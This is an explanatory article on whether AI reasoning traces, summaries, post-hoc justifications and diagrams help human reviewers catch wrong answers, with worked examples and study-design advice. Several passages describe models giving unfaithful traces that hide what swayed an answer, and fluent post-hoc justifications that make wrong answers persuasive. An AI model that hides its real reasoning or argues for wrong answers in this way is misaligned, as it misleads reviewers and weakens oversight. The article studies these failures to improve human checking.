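# Evaluating how well AI-generated explanations and diagrams support human checking

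## What reviewers do and what an explanation can add

AI systems often explain their answers with a written justification or a record of intermediate steps, and sometimes with a diagram or marked image. A reviewer, who must decide whether the answer is correct, can use this material as evidence. Researchers who evaluate these explanations want to know whether reviewers decide better with them than without them. An explanation can also simply persuade reviewers to accept more answers, including wrong ones. The research spans machine learning and human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants judge answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

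### One word problem, three displays

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a school problem to illustrate how solutions go wrong. Tony walks to a store 4 miles away at 2 miles per hour on weekends and runs there at 10 miles per hour on weekdays. If he goes on Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday, how many minutes does the trip take on average? Sunday's walk takes 120 minutes and each weekday run takes 24, for a total of 168 minutes and an average of 56.

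Suppose a model answers 84. A reviewer who sees only that number can solve the problem again and compare, which takes a minute or two for the Tony problem but might take days for a long proof. Otherwise, the reviewer can check whether the number is plausible. The average must lie between the shortest trip, 24, and the longest, 120. This check rules out 171, another wrong answer in the same paper, but not 84. A more careful reviewer might notice that two of the three trips are short, which pulls the average below the midpoint of 72, and suspect that 84 is wrong. By then the reviewer has done most of the work of solving the problem and still cannot tell where the model made its mistake. Sometimes the answer alone cannot identify the mistake even in principle, because different mistakes can lead to the same number. For example, inventing a 20-minute traffic jam and misreading 120 as 140 both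 give 62.6.

The reviewer may also see the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. Here it has six steps. The first five correctly work out 120 minutes for Sunday, 24 for each weekday and 168 in total, and the sixth divides 168 by 2. The reviewer can check the trace line by line, which is easier than producing a solution, and can name the faulty step. But they still have to notice that the sum in step five has three terms while step six divides by two. These facts are on different lines, and the division itself is correct, since 168 / 2 is 84.

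A diagram of reasoning shows the steps of an argument and how they depend on each other, usually as boxes and arrows. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built diagrams for problems like this one, with boxes for quantities and arrows for the operations that connect them. In such a diagram, Tony's three trips would be three boxes with arrows into a total of 168. The total and a box reading "number of trips: 2" would then feed the average. The reviewer could see in one place that three trips go into the total but the count is two. The reviewer could also see which results an error would affect. If 24 were wrong, the total and the average would be wrong too, but Sunday's 120 would still be correct.

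The same drawing helps much less with a different mistake. In another of the faulty solutions, the running speed is 20 miles per hour instead of 10. Each weekday trip then takes 12 minutes, the total comes to 144 and the average to 48. The later arithmetic and the arrows are all correct, so the reviewer can find the wrong number in the input box only by going back to the question. Zhou and colleagues keep the question beside the steps and give each quantity the same colour in both places, which makes this check quicker, but the reviewer still has to do it.

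These faulty solutions are tidier than real ones. Li and colleagues wrote them by hand as examples for GPT-4, which then produced a data set of 1,800, each with a single error in a single step. In real output, the link between trace and answer is weaker. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research in which the correctness of a trace correlates only loosely with the correctness of its answer. A bad step in a real trace is therefore a reason to doubt the answer, which may still be right. But if every step holds and the steps lead to the answer, the reviewer knows the answer is right, however the model actually reached it.

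### The kinds of explanatory material

Palod and colleagues wrote out one calculus problem in each text form a reviewer might see, and the forms differ more than their names suggest.

The **full trace**, from the model DeepSeek R1, is long and untidy. It contains a standard trick for the integral, an expression of doubt about the trick, a new derivation of it, the worked calculation and some deliberation about how to format the answer. A **summary** of the trace is far easier to read, but in this example a second model had reduced the central calculation to a remark that the necessary calculations give a certain result. This removed the false starts, but also the lines that a reviewer would need to check. A summary of Tony's trips could have the same problem if it reported a total of 168 minutes and an average of 84 without showing the divisor.

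A **post-hoc explanation** is a justification that a model writes after the answer is fixed. Palod and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek V3, the question and R1's answer, and told it to explain why that answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For the answer 84, DeepSeek V3 might write that Tony has two kinds of travelling day, walking days and running days, so the total is divided by two. This sounds like a reason, but it has no connection with how R1 arrived at 84, because DeepSeek V3 had no access to that.

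A **two-sided explanation** gives arguments for and against the answer. In the calculus example, the answer was correct, and the case against it was a list of mistakes someone could have made, such as a wrong sign that would have led to one of the other options. The reviewer has to work out whether any of them was made. If the answer were 84, a useful case against it would include the third trip, but the model might not include it.

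Diagrams of reasoning vary as much as the texts do. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses argument maps, in which boxes hold claims and lines mark support or objection. These maps suit a verbal puzzle with several candidate answers better than a calculation graph would. The interface in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) sets the steps out in a row, marks wrong ones in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect. The red marks can be mistaken, so the reviewer has to check them too.

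In **visual reasoning**, a model draws, crops or marks images as intermediate steps, for instance by enlarging one corner of a photograph before it reads a dial. The images then belong to the trace. (Wang and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, puzzles that come as pictures.)

Most people who use current AI products see only part of this range. Palod and colleagues, writing in May 2026, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary and withhold the trace. They leave open whether some of the displayed text is a post-hoc explanation, and users have no way to tell. DeepSeek R1 exposes its full trace. For software developers who build on Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the thinking text by default and supplies a summary to those who opt in. In its *extended thinking* documentation for the earlier Claude 4 models, Anthropic described summaries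 as a way to keep the benefits of long reasoning while preventing misuse, a reason unrelated to what reviewers need. The two-sided explanations and diagrams described above come from research prototypes, although anybody can ask a chatbot for either.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace, a sequence of tokens (the small units of text that a model produces), from the visible form in which a product presents it. The same trace can appear as a paragraph, as numbered steps or as a plan followed by its execution, and reviewers may do well with one form and badly with another.

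### Four outcomes and two kinds of mistake

Whatever material reviewers get, they end each check by accepting or rejecting an answer that is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The answer is right (56) | The answer is wrong (84) |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **The reviewer rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

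*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. When a person is checking a single answer, overreliance means accepting a wrong one. The paper's examples include a programmer who accepts code with security holes, and the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Overreliance is usually unintentional. The lawyers failed to see that they needed a safeguard, rather than deciding to skip one.

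Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct output. In a 1997 typology of how people use automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse." Psychologists later used the term "algorithm aversion" for a habit of ignoring a system's good recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may underrely because they overrate their own ability or remember the system's past errors. Underreliance often wastes work, as when a reviewer needlessly recalculates Tony's 56 minutes. It can do much more harm, for instance when a doctor dismisses a correct warning.

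An ideal explanation leads reviewers to reject wrong answers they would have accepted and to accept right answers they would have rejected. A merely persuasive one makes them more likely to accept any answer, so correct acceptances and overreliance both increase. One so confusing that it puts reviewers off would reduce overreliance, but it would also lead them to reject more right answers. A single cell of the table therefore can't show whether an explanation helps.

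The table also doesn't show reviewers' reasons. A reviewer might reject 84 because they think Tony's running speed is wrong, and that would still count as a correct rejection. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked participants to name the faulty step as well as judge the solution, which makes lucky guesses easier to spot.

Developers and researchers often report instead that users liked an explanation, found it helpful or trusted the system more after reading it. These ratings matter for some purposes, since people will not use a display they cannot stand, but they are poor evidence of how well an explanation supports checking. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether an explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The one-sided post-hoc explanations got the largest share of yes answers, even though a different model had written them afterwards. Studies by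 Lim and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both found that readers preferred formats that served them worse.

More trust is welcome if the system gives the correct answer, 56, and harmful if it gives 84, but a questionnaire about trust in the system does not distinguish these cases. Trust is also an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior, and either can occur without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a reviewer who has to check forty answers before lunch may accept most of them without trusting any.

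### From highlighted features to written arguments

Research on explaining AI developed around a different sort of system, typically a narrow model that did one task. Often this was a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Such a model could be quite reliable and still give its users no idea why it had produced a given output. The standard explanations were saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that weighed most in the decision, and feature-importance scores, which rate how much each entry in a table weighed, such as income or age in a loan application.

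Palod and colleagues describe the aim as raising trust in a system that did not communicate in the user's language. An influential 2016 paper by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin was titled *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. Doubts about that aim predate chatbots. By 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had shown that explanations could make people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right, and others later proposed measuring reliance on good and bad advice separately.

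Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, changed what there was to evaluate because they can explain any answer on request, in the user's own language. Their step-by-step text came from work on problem solving rather than from explanation research. Around 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems if they wrote out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and many variants followed. Lim and colleagues catalogue 25 such methods, nearly all of which were originally tested on whether the model's answers were correct. Products then began to show users this kind of text as an account of the answer, although hardly anybody had tested whether it helped readers find mistakes.

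The older worries about explanations also apply to language models, which add a new one. A saliency map that highlights the wrong corner of an X-ray may look odd to a radiologist, and it contains no argument that could persuade them otherwise. A language model gives reasons for its wrong answers in the same assured prose that it uses when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that readers mistake this polish for reliability. Palod and colleagues suspect that training adds to the problem, because developers tune models towards responses that people find satisfying, and a satisfying explanation leaves readers feeling that they have understood. They say this part is speculation. Whether or not they are right, reviewers who once had to ask why a system gave no reasons now have to judge whether fluent reasons are any good.

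## Choosing a criterion for explanation quality

Whether a fluent explanation is good depends on what the reader wants from it. Researchers judge explanations by at least five criteria: faithfulness, plausibility, simulatability, verifiability and user satisfaction. An explanation can do well on one and badly on another, and people often assume one property when they have evidence only of another. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that, of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, about 21.7% relied on traces to show how a model reasons, in pipelines or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful.

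### The five criteria and their usual tests

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers look for indirect signs. In a common test, they add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning trace never mentions the hint, the trace is unfaithful. Other tests delete a step from the trace and check whether what follows changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results vary across tasks and models. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but useless. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's numerical weights, which are faithful by definition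 but which no reader could use to predict an answer.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings. A plausible explanation can still mislead readers about the model. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered yes, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered no. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

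The BLT example fails on simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict what the model will do on other inputs. In the usual test, a participant sees a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered version. They then predict again with the explanation in view, and the explanation's score is the improvement in their accuracy. As a control, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, chose examples so that the model was wrong on half of them, because otherwise participants could score well by answering the questions correctly themselves.

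A simulatable explanation, one that lets readers predict the model's output on other inputs, doesn't necessarily help them check an answer. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. An explanation that mentions age lets a reader predict the different diagnoses, but it doesn't show whether either patient has heart disease.

Verifiability is the criterion that covers this. It is how well an explanation lets a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one. To test it, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the explanation, and count how many of each they accept. Averaging the success rates on right and wrong answers gives a balanced score. An explanation can pass this test without being faithful to how the model got its answer. If one model answers 56 to the problem about Tony's trips and a different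 model then writes out a correct calculation, the calculation proves the answer right even though it may have nothing to do with how the first model got it.

User satisfaction is how much readers like an explanation or feel helped by it, usually measured with a questionnaire. It overlaps with plausibility, though a reader can find a long calculation convincing and still hate reading it. Readers would probably still give a high rating to a short summary of Tony's trips that left out the faulty divisor. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that the ratings predicted success on the simulation test. For text examples, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between a 2.9-point fall and a 5.2-point rise, so a small relationship remains possible.

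### When checking is cheaper than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that verifiability matters far more than faithfulness when a reviewer has one answer to accept or reject. Without an explanation, the reviewer can trust the model, ignore it or solve the problem again. An explanation improves the decision only if it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Otherwise, a careful reviewer might as well solve the problem themselves, and a hurried one will trust the model.

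Their arithmetic shows how a reviewer could benefit from a model that is usually wrong if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person gets 80% of problems right alone and the model gets only 10% right. If the explanations let the person recognize every correct answer from the model, they can accept those and solve the other 90% themselves. The person's expected accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, higher than either would achieve alone. This calculation assumes that the person checks flawlessly and does equally well on the remaining problems.

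The clearest case is a maze in which the model claims that a route exists from the entrance to the exit and draws the route as its explanation. The reviewer only has to follow the line and look for walls, which takes much less time than searching the maze. If the line crosses a wall, the reviewer learns only that this route fails, since another might exist. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the model claims to have picked the nearest. A single drawn path is little help in checking that claim. They suggest that drawing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, but the reviewer would still have to trust that no shorter path exists.

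A cited passage can work in a similar way. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a reliable encyclopedia, the reviewer can confirm the answer by reading one sentence. This depends on the source being trustworthy and actually containing the sentence, not on the highlighting. In Fok and Weld's example of the same format, a model wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted words will probably agree with the model, because those words are positive.

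Medical judgments are harder. Suppose a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights the region that weighed most in its decision. If the highlight falls outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the model, but still has to read the scan because the patient may have cancer anyway. If the highlight falls on a suspicious shadow, it may save some searching, but the radiologist still has to do the hard part, which is deciding whether the shadow is a tumour. Some medical predictions, such as whether a cancer will return, can't be checked at the time. In such cases, Fok and Weld think it reasonable to rely on whichever is expected to do better, the doctor or the model, and judging that takes a track record more than an explanation.

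Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the model's answer, people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the model's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. A new experiment that varied only how much effort checking took would be a stronger test.

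### An answer that is its own evidence

Some answers need no explanation. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from its derivatives, and wherever the determinant is not zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be reversible, so no two points can land in the same place, however far apart they are.

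In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the map as three explicit polynomials, with Jacobian determinant −2, and lists three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check both claims. The shortest polynomial is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) every term is 0. The other two polynomials take a few more lines, and the determinant is a longer but routine calculation.

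None of this shows how Claude Fable found the map or why it works. The determinant could have had as many as 1,329 non-constant terms, but all of them cancel, which Tao says looks like a "massive miracle". His post then gives a reason. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same product. Mathematicians learn a lot from this explanation, but it doesn't make the counterexample any more certain. Parts of the counterexample remain unexplained. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the polynomials, but not their coefficients.

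Few answers are this easy to check. One example can refute a general claim, but proving the conjecture in two dimensions, where it is still open, would require an argument that covers every possible map. For long arguments, mathematicians can use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) check the counterexample with a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL.

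After a machine check, nobody has to check the individual steps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. If the file defined the Jacobian wrongly, Isabelle could accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Ramos and colleagues reduce this risk by also proving that the entries of their formal Jacobian match the intended ones. A reader should still check the remaining definitions and any assumptions. Outside mathematics, the mistake is often in the translation into formal terms. For example, a proof assistant would accept that 168 / 2 = 84, but a person would still have to count Tony's trips.

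### How readers misjudge traces

For most answers, reviewers have only text to go on, and they may read a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace influenced a later one. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for grade-school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it, and asked them to pick that one.

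Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%, and neither a technical background nor extra time made a detectable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy also differed between the models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing.

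In one of the problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. A later sentence gives the length of each sprint, so the obvious guess about what influenced it is an earlier sentence containing the same number. Deleting that sentence made no real difference, presumably because the number is also in the problem. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change the later sentence. People are evidently bad at seeing how a model uses its own text, but a participant could fail this test completely and still notice if James's total were wrong. Levy and colleagues didn't ask anyone to look for mistakes, and the models had solved every problem correctly.

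Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, using models as the readers. They had small Qwen3 models continue a solution 50 times from each step, recorded how often the continuations reached the original answer, and counted a step as important if it changed that rate. In one geometry solution, two sentences raised almost the same doubt about a possible error. One had no effect, while the other, which exposed a misplaced point, increased the rate from about 52% to 94%. Judge models that saw only the text were poor at finding the important steps. Training them helped considerably on solutions with wrong answers, but on correct solutions they still reached only 10–20% of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

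A step can be unimportant in this sense and still matter to a reviewer. If a model would almost certainly work out Tony's 120 minutes for Sunday anyway, writing the number down hardly changes its chances of reaching the final answer. But the total still depends on that number, so a reviewer who skipped it could miss a mistake.

Readers' ratings of reasoning text also diverge from how well it works for training a model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text. Full DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the best results for three of the four. The researchers then had 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, rate five examples. Participants gave the R1 traces about 3.4 out of 5 for interpretability, the lowest score, and found them the most tiring to read. They preferred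 short traces that a program had built from the relevant facts, though these traces were among the worst for training. The researchers didn't test whether people could catch more wrong answers with the traces they liked.

To compare plausibility with simulatability, Chen and colleagues asked people how plausible each explanation was and measured how often predictions based on it were correct. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.012). Noisy ratings can't fully explain this, since the raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388. Training a model to produce explanations that people approve of may therefore not help them predict its behavior.

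### Evidence that self-explanations do help

Models' accounts of themselves can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a simulation test on 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases from areas such as health, business and ethics. Other models made the predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. The score was the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, with scores from 11% to 37%.

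Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It was consistent, but the other model's explanation still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. In 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong conclusion. In one, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

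People seem to gain less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar test to both. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model judge and about 15 for a stronger one. For 28 human volunteers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The human study was small, and the benefit varied with how the researchers had altered the questions, but one would expect this large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy if the explanations mostly persuade. Hong and Roth describe participants who had predicted correctly and then changed their minds because of a convincing but irrelevant detail.

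### Matching the criterion to the check

The practical rule is to ask what the reader will do with the explanation, then test how well they do it. For example, a doctor who must accept or reject a single diagnosis from a model needs an explanation that helps verify it, and it hardly matters whether that explanation is faithful. If nothing could make the diagnosis easier to check, the doctor is better off relying on the model's record on similar patients.

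Managers deciding whether to use the model on a new group of patients need to know where it is likely to go wrong, so they should test simulatability by having their own staff predict its outputs. An investigator who suspects that the model has been using patients' race should test faithfulness, as should anyone who monitors traces for signs of harmful intent. Both should use more than one faithfulness test, since the tests can disagree. They should also be careful about comparing developers' figures, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure faithfulness in different ways (*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

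Satisfaction ratings can show whether doctors are likely to keep using the display. Plausibility ratings are mainly useful as a warning. If doctors find explanations for wrong diagnoses as convincing as those for right ones, they can't judge a diagnosis by how convincing its explanation sounds, and the hospital should give them something they can check.

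## Designing a study with human reviewers

Suppose a hospital tests whether a model's explanations help its doctors catch wrong diagnoses. The result will depend on choices that look like administrative details, such as how many of the diagnoses are wrong and whether the doctors write down their own diagnosis first.

### Proxy tasks and ratings

Researchers often save money by using a proxy task, which is close to the real decision but not the same. The simulation test is a proxy task if researchers use it on the assumption that explanations which help people predict a model also help them decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption by running both tasks with the same material. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether meals exceeded a certain fat content, and a quarter of its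 judgments were wrong. Its explanation was either a list of the ingredients it had recognized or four photographs of similar meals. In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them were given the AI's verdict and explanation as advice.

In the proxy task, where people predicted the AI's decisions, 62% preferred the photographs. Of those who judged meals with explanations, 63% preferred the lists, but when the AI was wrong, they judged only 48% of meals correctly with lists, compared with 63% with photographs. The proxy task did not reveal this gap, because people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either format. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

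They suspect the difference comes from effort. People can't predict the AI's answer without studying its explanation, but people judging a meal can skip the explanation and take the AI's advice. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them think harder. The group was small and mostly graduate students, but the result is a good reason to keep think-aloud sessions separate from the main measurement.

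Later work supports the warning about ratings. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it (a correlation of 0.425). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, most of which also collected ratings. They concluded that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

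### Who reviews

In 20 of those 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them in a day, and they are a sensible choice for testing a chatbot that anybody might use, but a poor substitute for radiologists. Students know some of the subject and are easier to find than professionals, but they haven't learned which mistakes matter in practice. Experts are the right participants for testing a tool made for experts, but a study may get only a dozen, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

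Results from one group may not apply to another. In a meta-analysis of many experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) found that crowd workers tended to gain less from AI help than other participants. The crowd workers may also have had different tasks, so this doesn't show that the difference came from the people themselves.

Researchers need to know how well any group of reviewers does without help. People who can't do the task have little to go on except how convincing an explanation sounds. If nearly everyone can do it, they will catch the errors without an explanation. A pilot study can measure this. In pilots for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that crowd workers correctly judged whether a beer review was positive 87% of the time and correctly answered 67% of a set of law-school admission questions. For the law-school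 questions they screened participants, and only 35% of 508 recruits passed and completed the task. The screening kept out people who were guessing, but it also means that the results apply to people who are fairly good at such questions.

### Natural and seeded errors

Natural errors, meaning those a model actually made, are the best guide to what reviewers will face. But somebody has to find and label them, some kinds are rare, and experts may disagree about whether an answer is wrong. Bansal and colleagues used a real classifier's mistakes and kept only reviews with an unambiguous answer, which made scoring fair but also made the task somewhat less ambiguous than real checking.

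When researchers seed errors, they know exactly which step is wrong and can include as many errors of each kind as they like. Zhou and colleagues used fifty solutions of four to seven steps for each of nine kinds of error, so that they could compare the kinds. But a seeded error may not fit its surroundings. A model that misreads a speed will usually write several more sentences consistent with the misreading, whereas a planted number may contradict the next line and so be easier to spot. Seeded errors are therefore better for finding out which mistakes a display helps reviewers catch, and natural errors are better for estimating how much the display would help in practice.

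### How many answers should be wrong?

If a model is wrong once in fifty answers, a participant who reviews fifty answers will see one error on average, and the study will need a very large number of participants to collect enough errors. Researchers therefore raise the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. The base rate was 16% for the beer reviews, 25% for the meals, and 90% in Zhou and colleagues' pool of solutions.

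The base rate of wrong answers affects what a reviewer should do. Suppose an oddity appears in 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If 10% of all answers are wrong, an answer with the oddity has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer should accept it. If half of all answers are wrong, the chance is 75%, and the reviewer should reject it. The reviewer has noticed the same thing in both cases, so their discrimination is the same and only their acceptance bias should differ.

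Participants who don't know the base rate of errors have to guess it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call people's decisions biased unless a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from what the study told them. Participants therefore need to be told how common errors are and how the researchers will score each kind of mistake. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flawed decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Telling participants the base rate takes one sentence, and practice items with the answers marked give them a feel for it. This makes the study somewhat less realistic, since people at work seldom know the figure, though they learn something about it from experience.

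### Right answers with wrong explanations

In many studies, the explanation is right exactly when the answer is right. Real models also produce right answers with wrong explanations and wrong answers with right explanations, as the problem about Tony's trips can show.

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right (56)** | 120 + 24 + 24 = 168, and 168 / 3 = 56 | 100 + 34 + 34 = 168, and 168 / 3 = 56 |
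| **Answer wrong (84)** | The steps reach 56, but the model reports 84 | 120 + 24 + 24 = 168, and 168 / 2 = 84 |

If a study has only the top-left and bottom-right cells, researchers can't tell whether reviewers responded to the answer or to the explanation. Researchers who include the top-right cell must also specify what reviewers should judge. A reviewer who rejects that solution because Tony's walk takes 120 minutes has read carefully, but would be marked wrong if scoring is based on the answer.

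*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, isolated the effect of the explanations that accompany AI advice. In the study, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, which few people can do well. GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers used only cases where it was correct. One group worked alone, one saw only the advice, one saw the advice with a correct explanation, and one saw the advice with an explanation that described features of a different style. Each participant classified 6 buildings alone, 12 in their assigned condition and 6 more alone, then described each style in their own words.

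| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy in main task | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The advice was always right, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 100%. The wrong explanations therefore lowered scores by leading people to reject right answers. Participants who saw them did significantly worse than those who saw correct explanations, but not significantly worse than those who saw only the advice.

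Spitzer and colleagues also describe a "misinformation effect" that harms people after they stop using the AI. The evidence for this is mixed. The two explanation groups differed in later accuracy by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, and people who had seen wrong explanations did about as well as people who had seen none. But those who had seen wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than the advice-only group did, so they may have picked up some false ideas that the test of six photographs didn't detect.

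A study of checking needs to include wrong advice, because a study with only correct advice can't show whether a faulty explanation helps people notice a faulty answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite a bird identification experiment by Katelyn Morrison and others that varied whether the advice and the explanations were correct. In that experiment, wrong explanations misled people who knew little about birds.

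### Comparison conditions

The Karlsruhe figures also show why the choice of comparison matters. People with advice and a correct explanation outperformed people working alone by almost 32 points, but advice without an explanation accounted for 27 of those points. Without an answer-only group, researchers would have credited the explanation with all 32. Bansal and colleagues used a stricter comparison by showing the comparison group the AI's confidence along with its answer, since a confidence score is easy to display and may be just as useful as an explanation.

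If an explanation quotes or summarizes documents, another group should get the documents without the explanation. Otherwise, any benefit might be due to the documents alone. Results from the group that works without AI show whether the AI helps at all and how hard each item is.

The last comparison is with the AI alone. In a study where reviewers accept or reject the AI's answers, this takes no extra work, because the AI's accuracy is the share of those answers that were right. Yet researchers often leave it out. In the 2026 meta-analysis, only 171 of 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone.

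Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that, in nearly all of them, the AI would have done better by itself. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, but the AI managed 87%. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often. A better test is complementary performance, in which person and AI together do better than either does alone.

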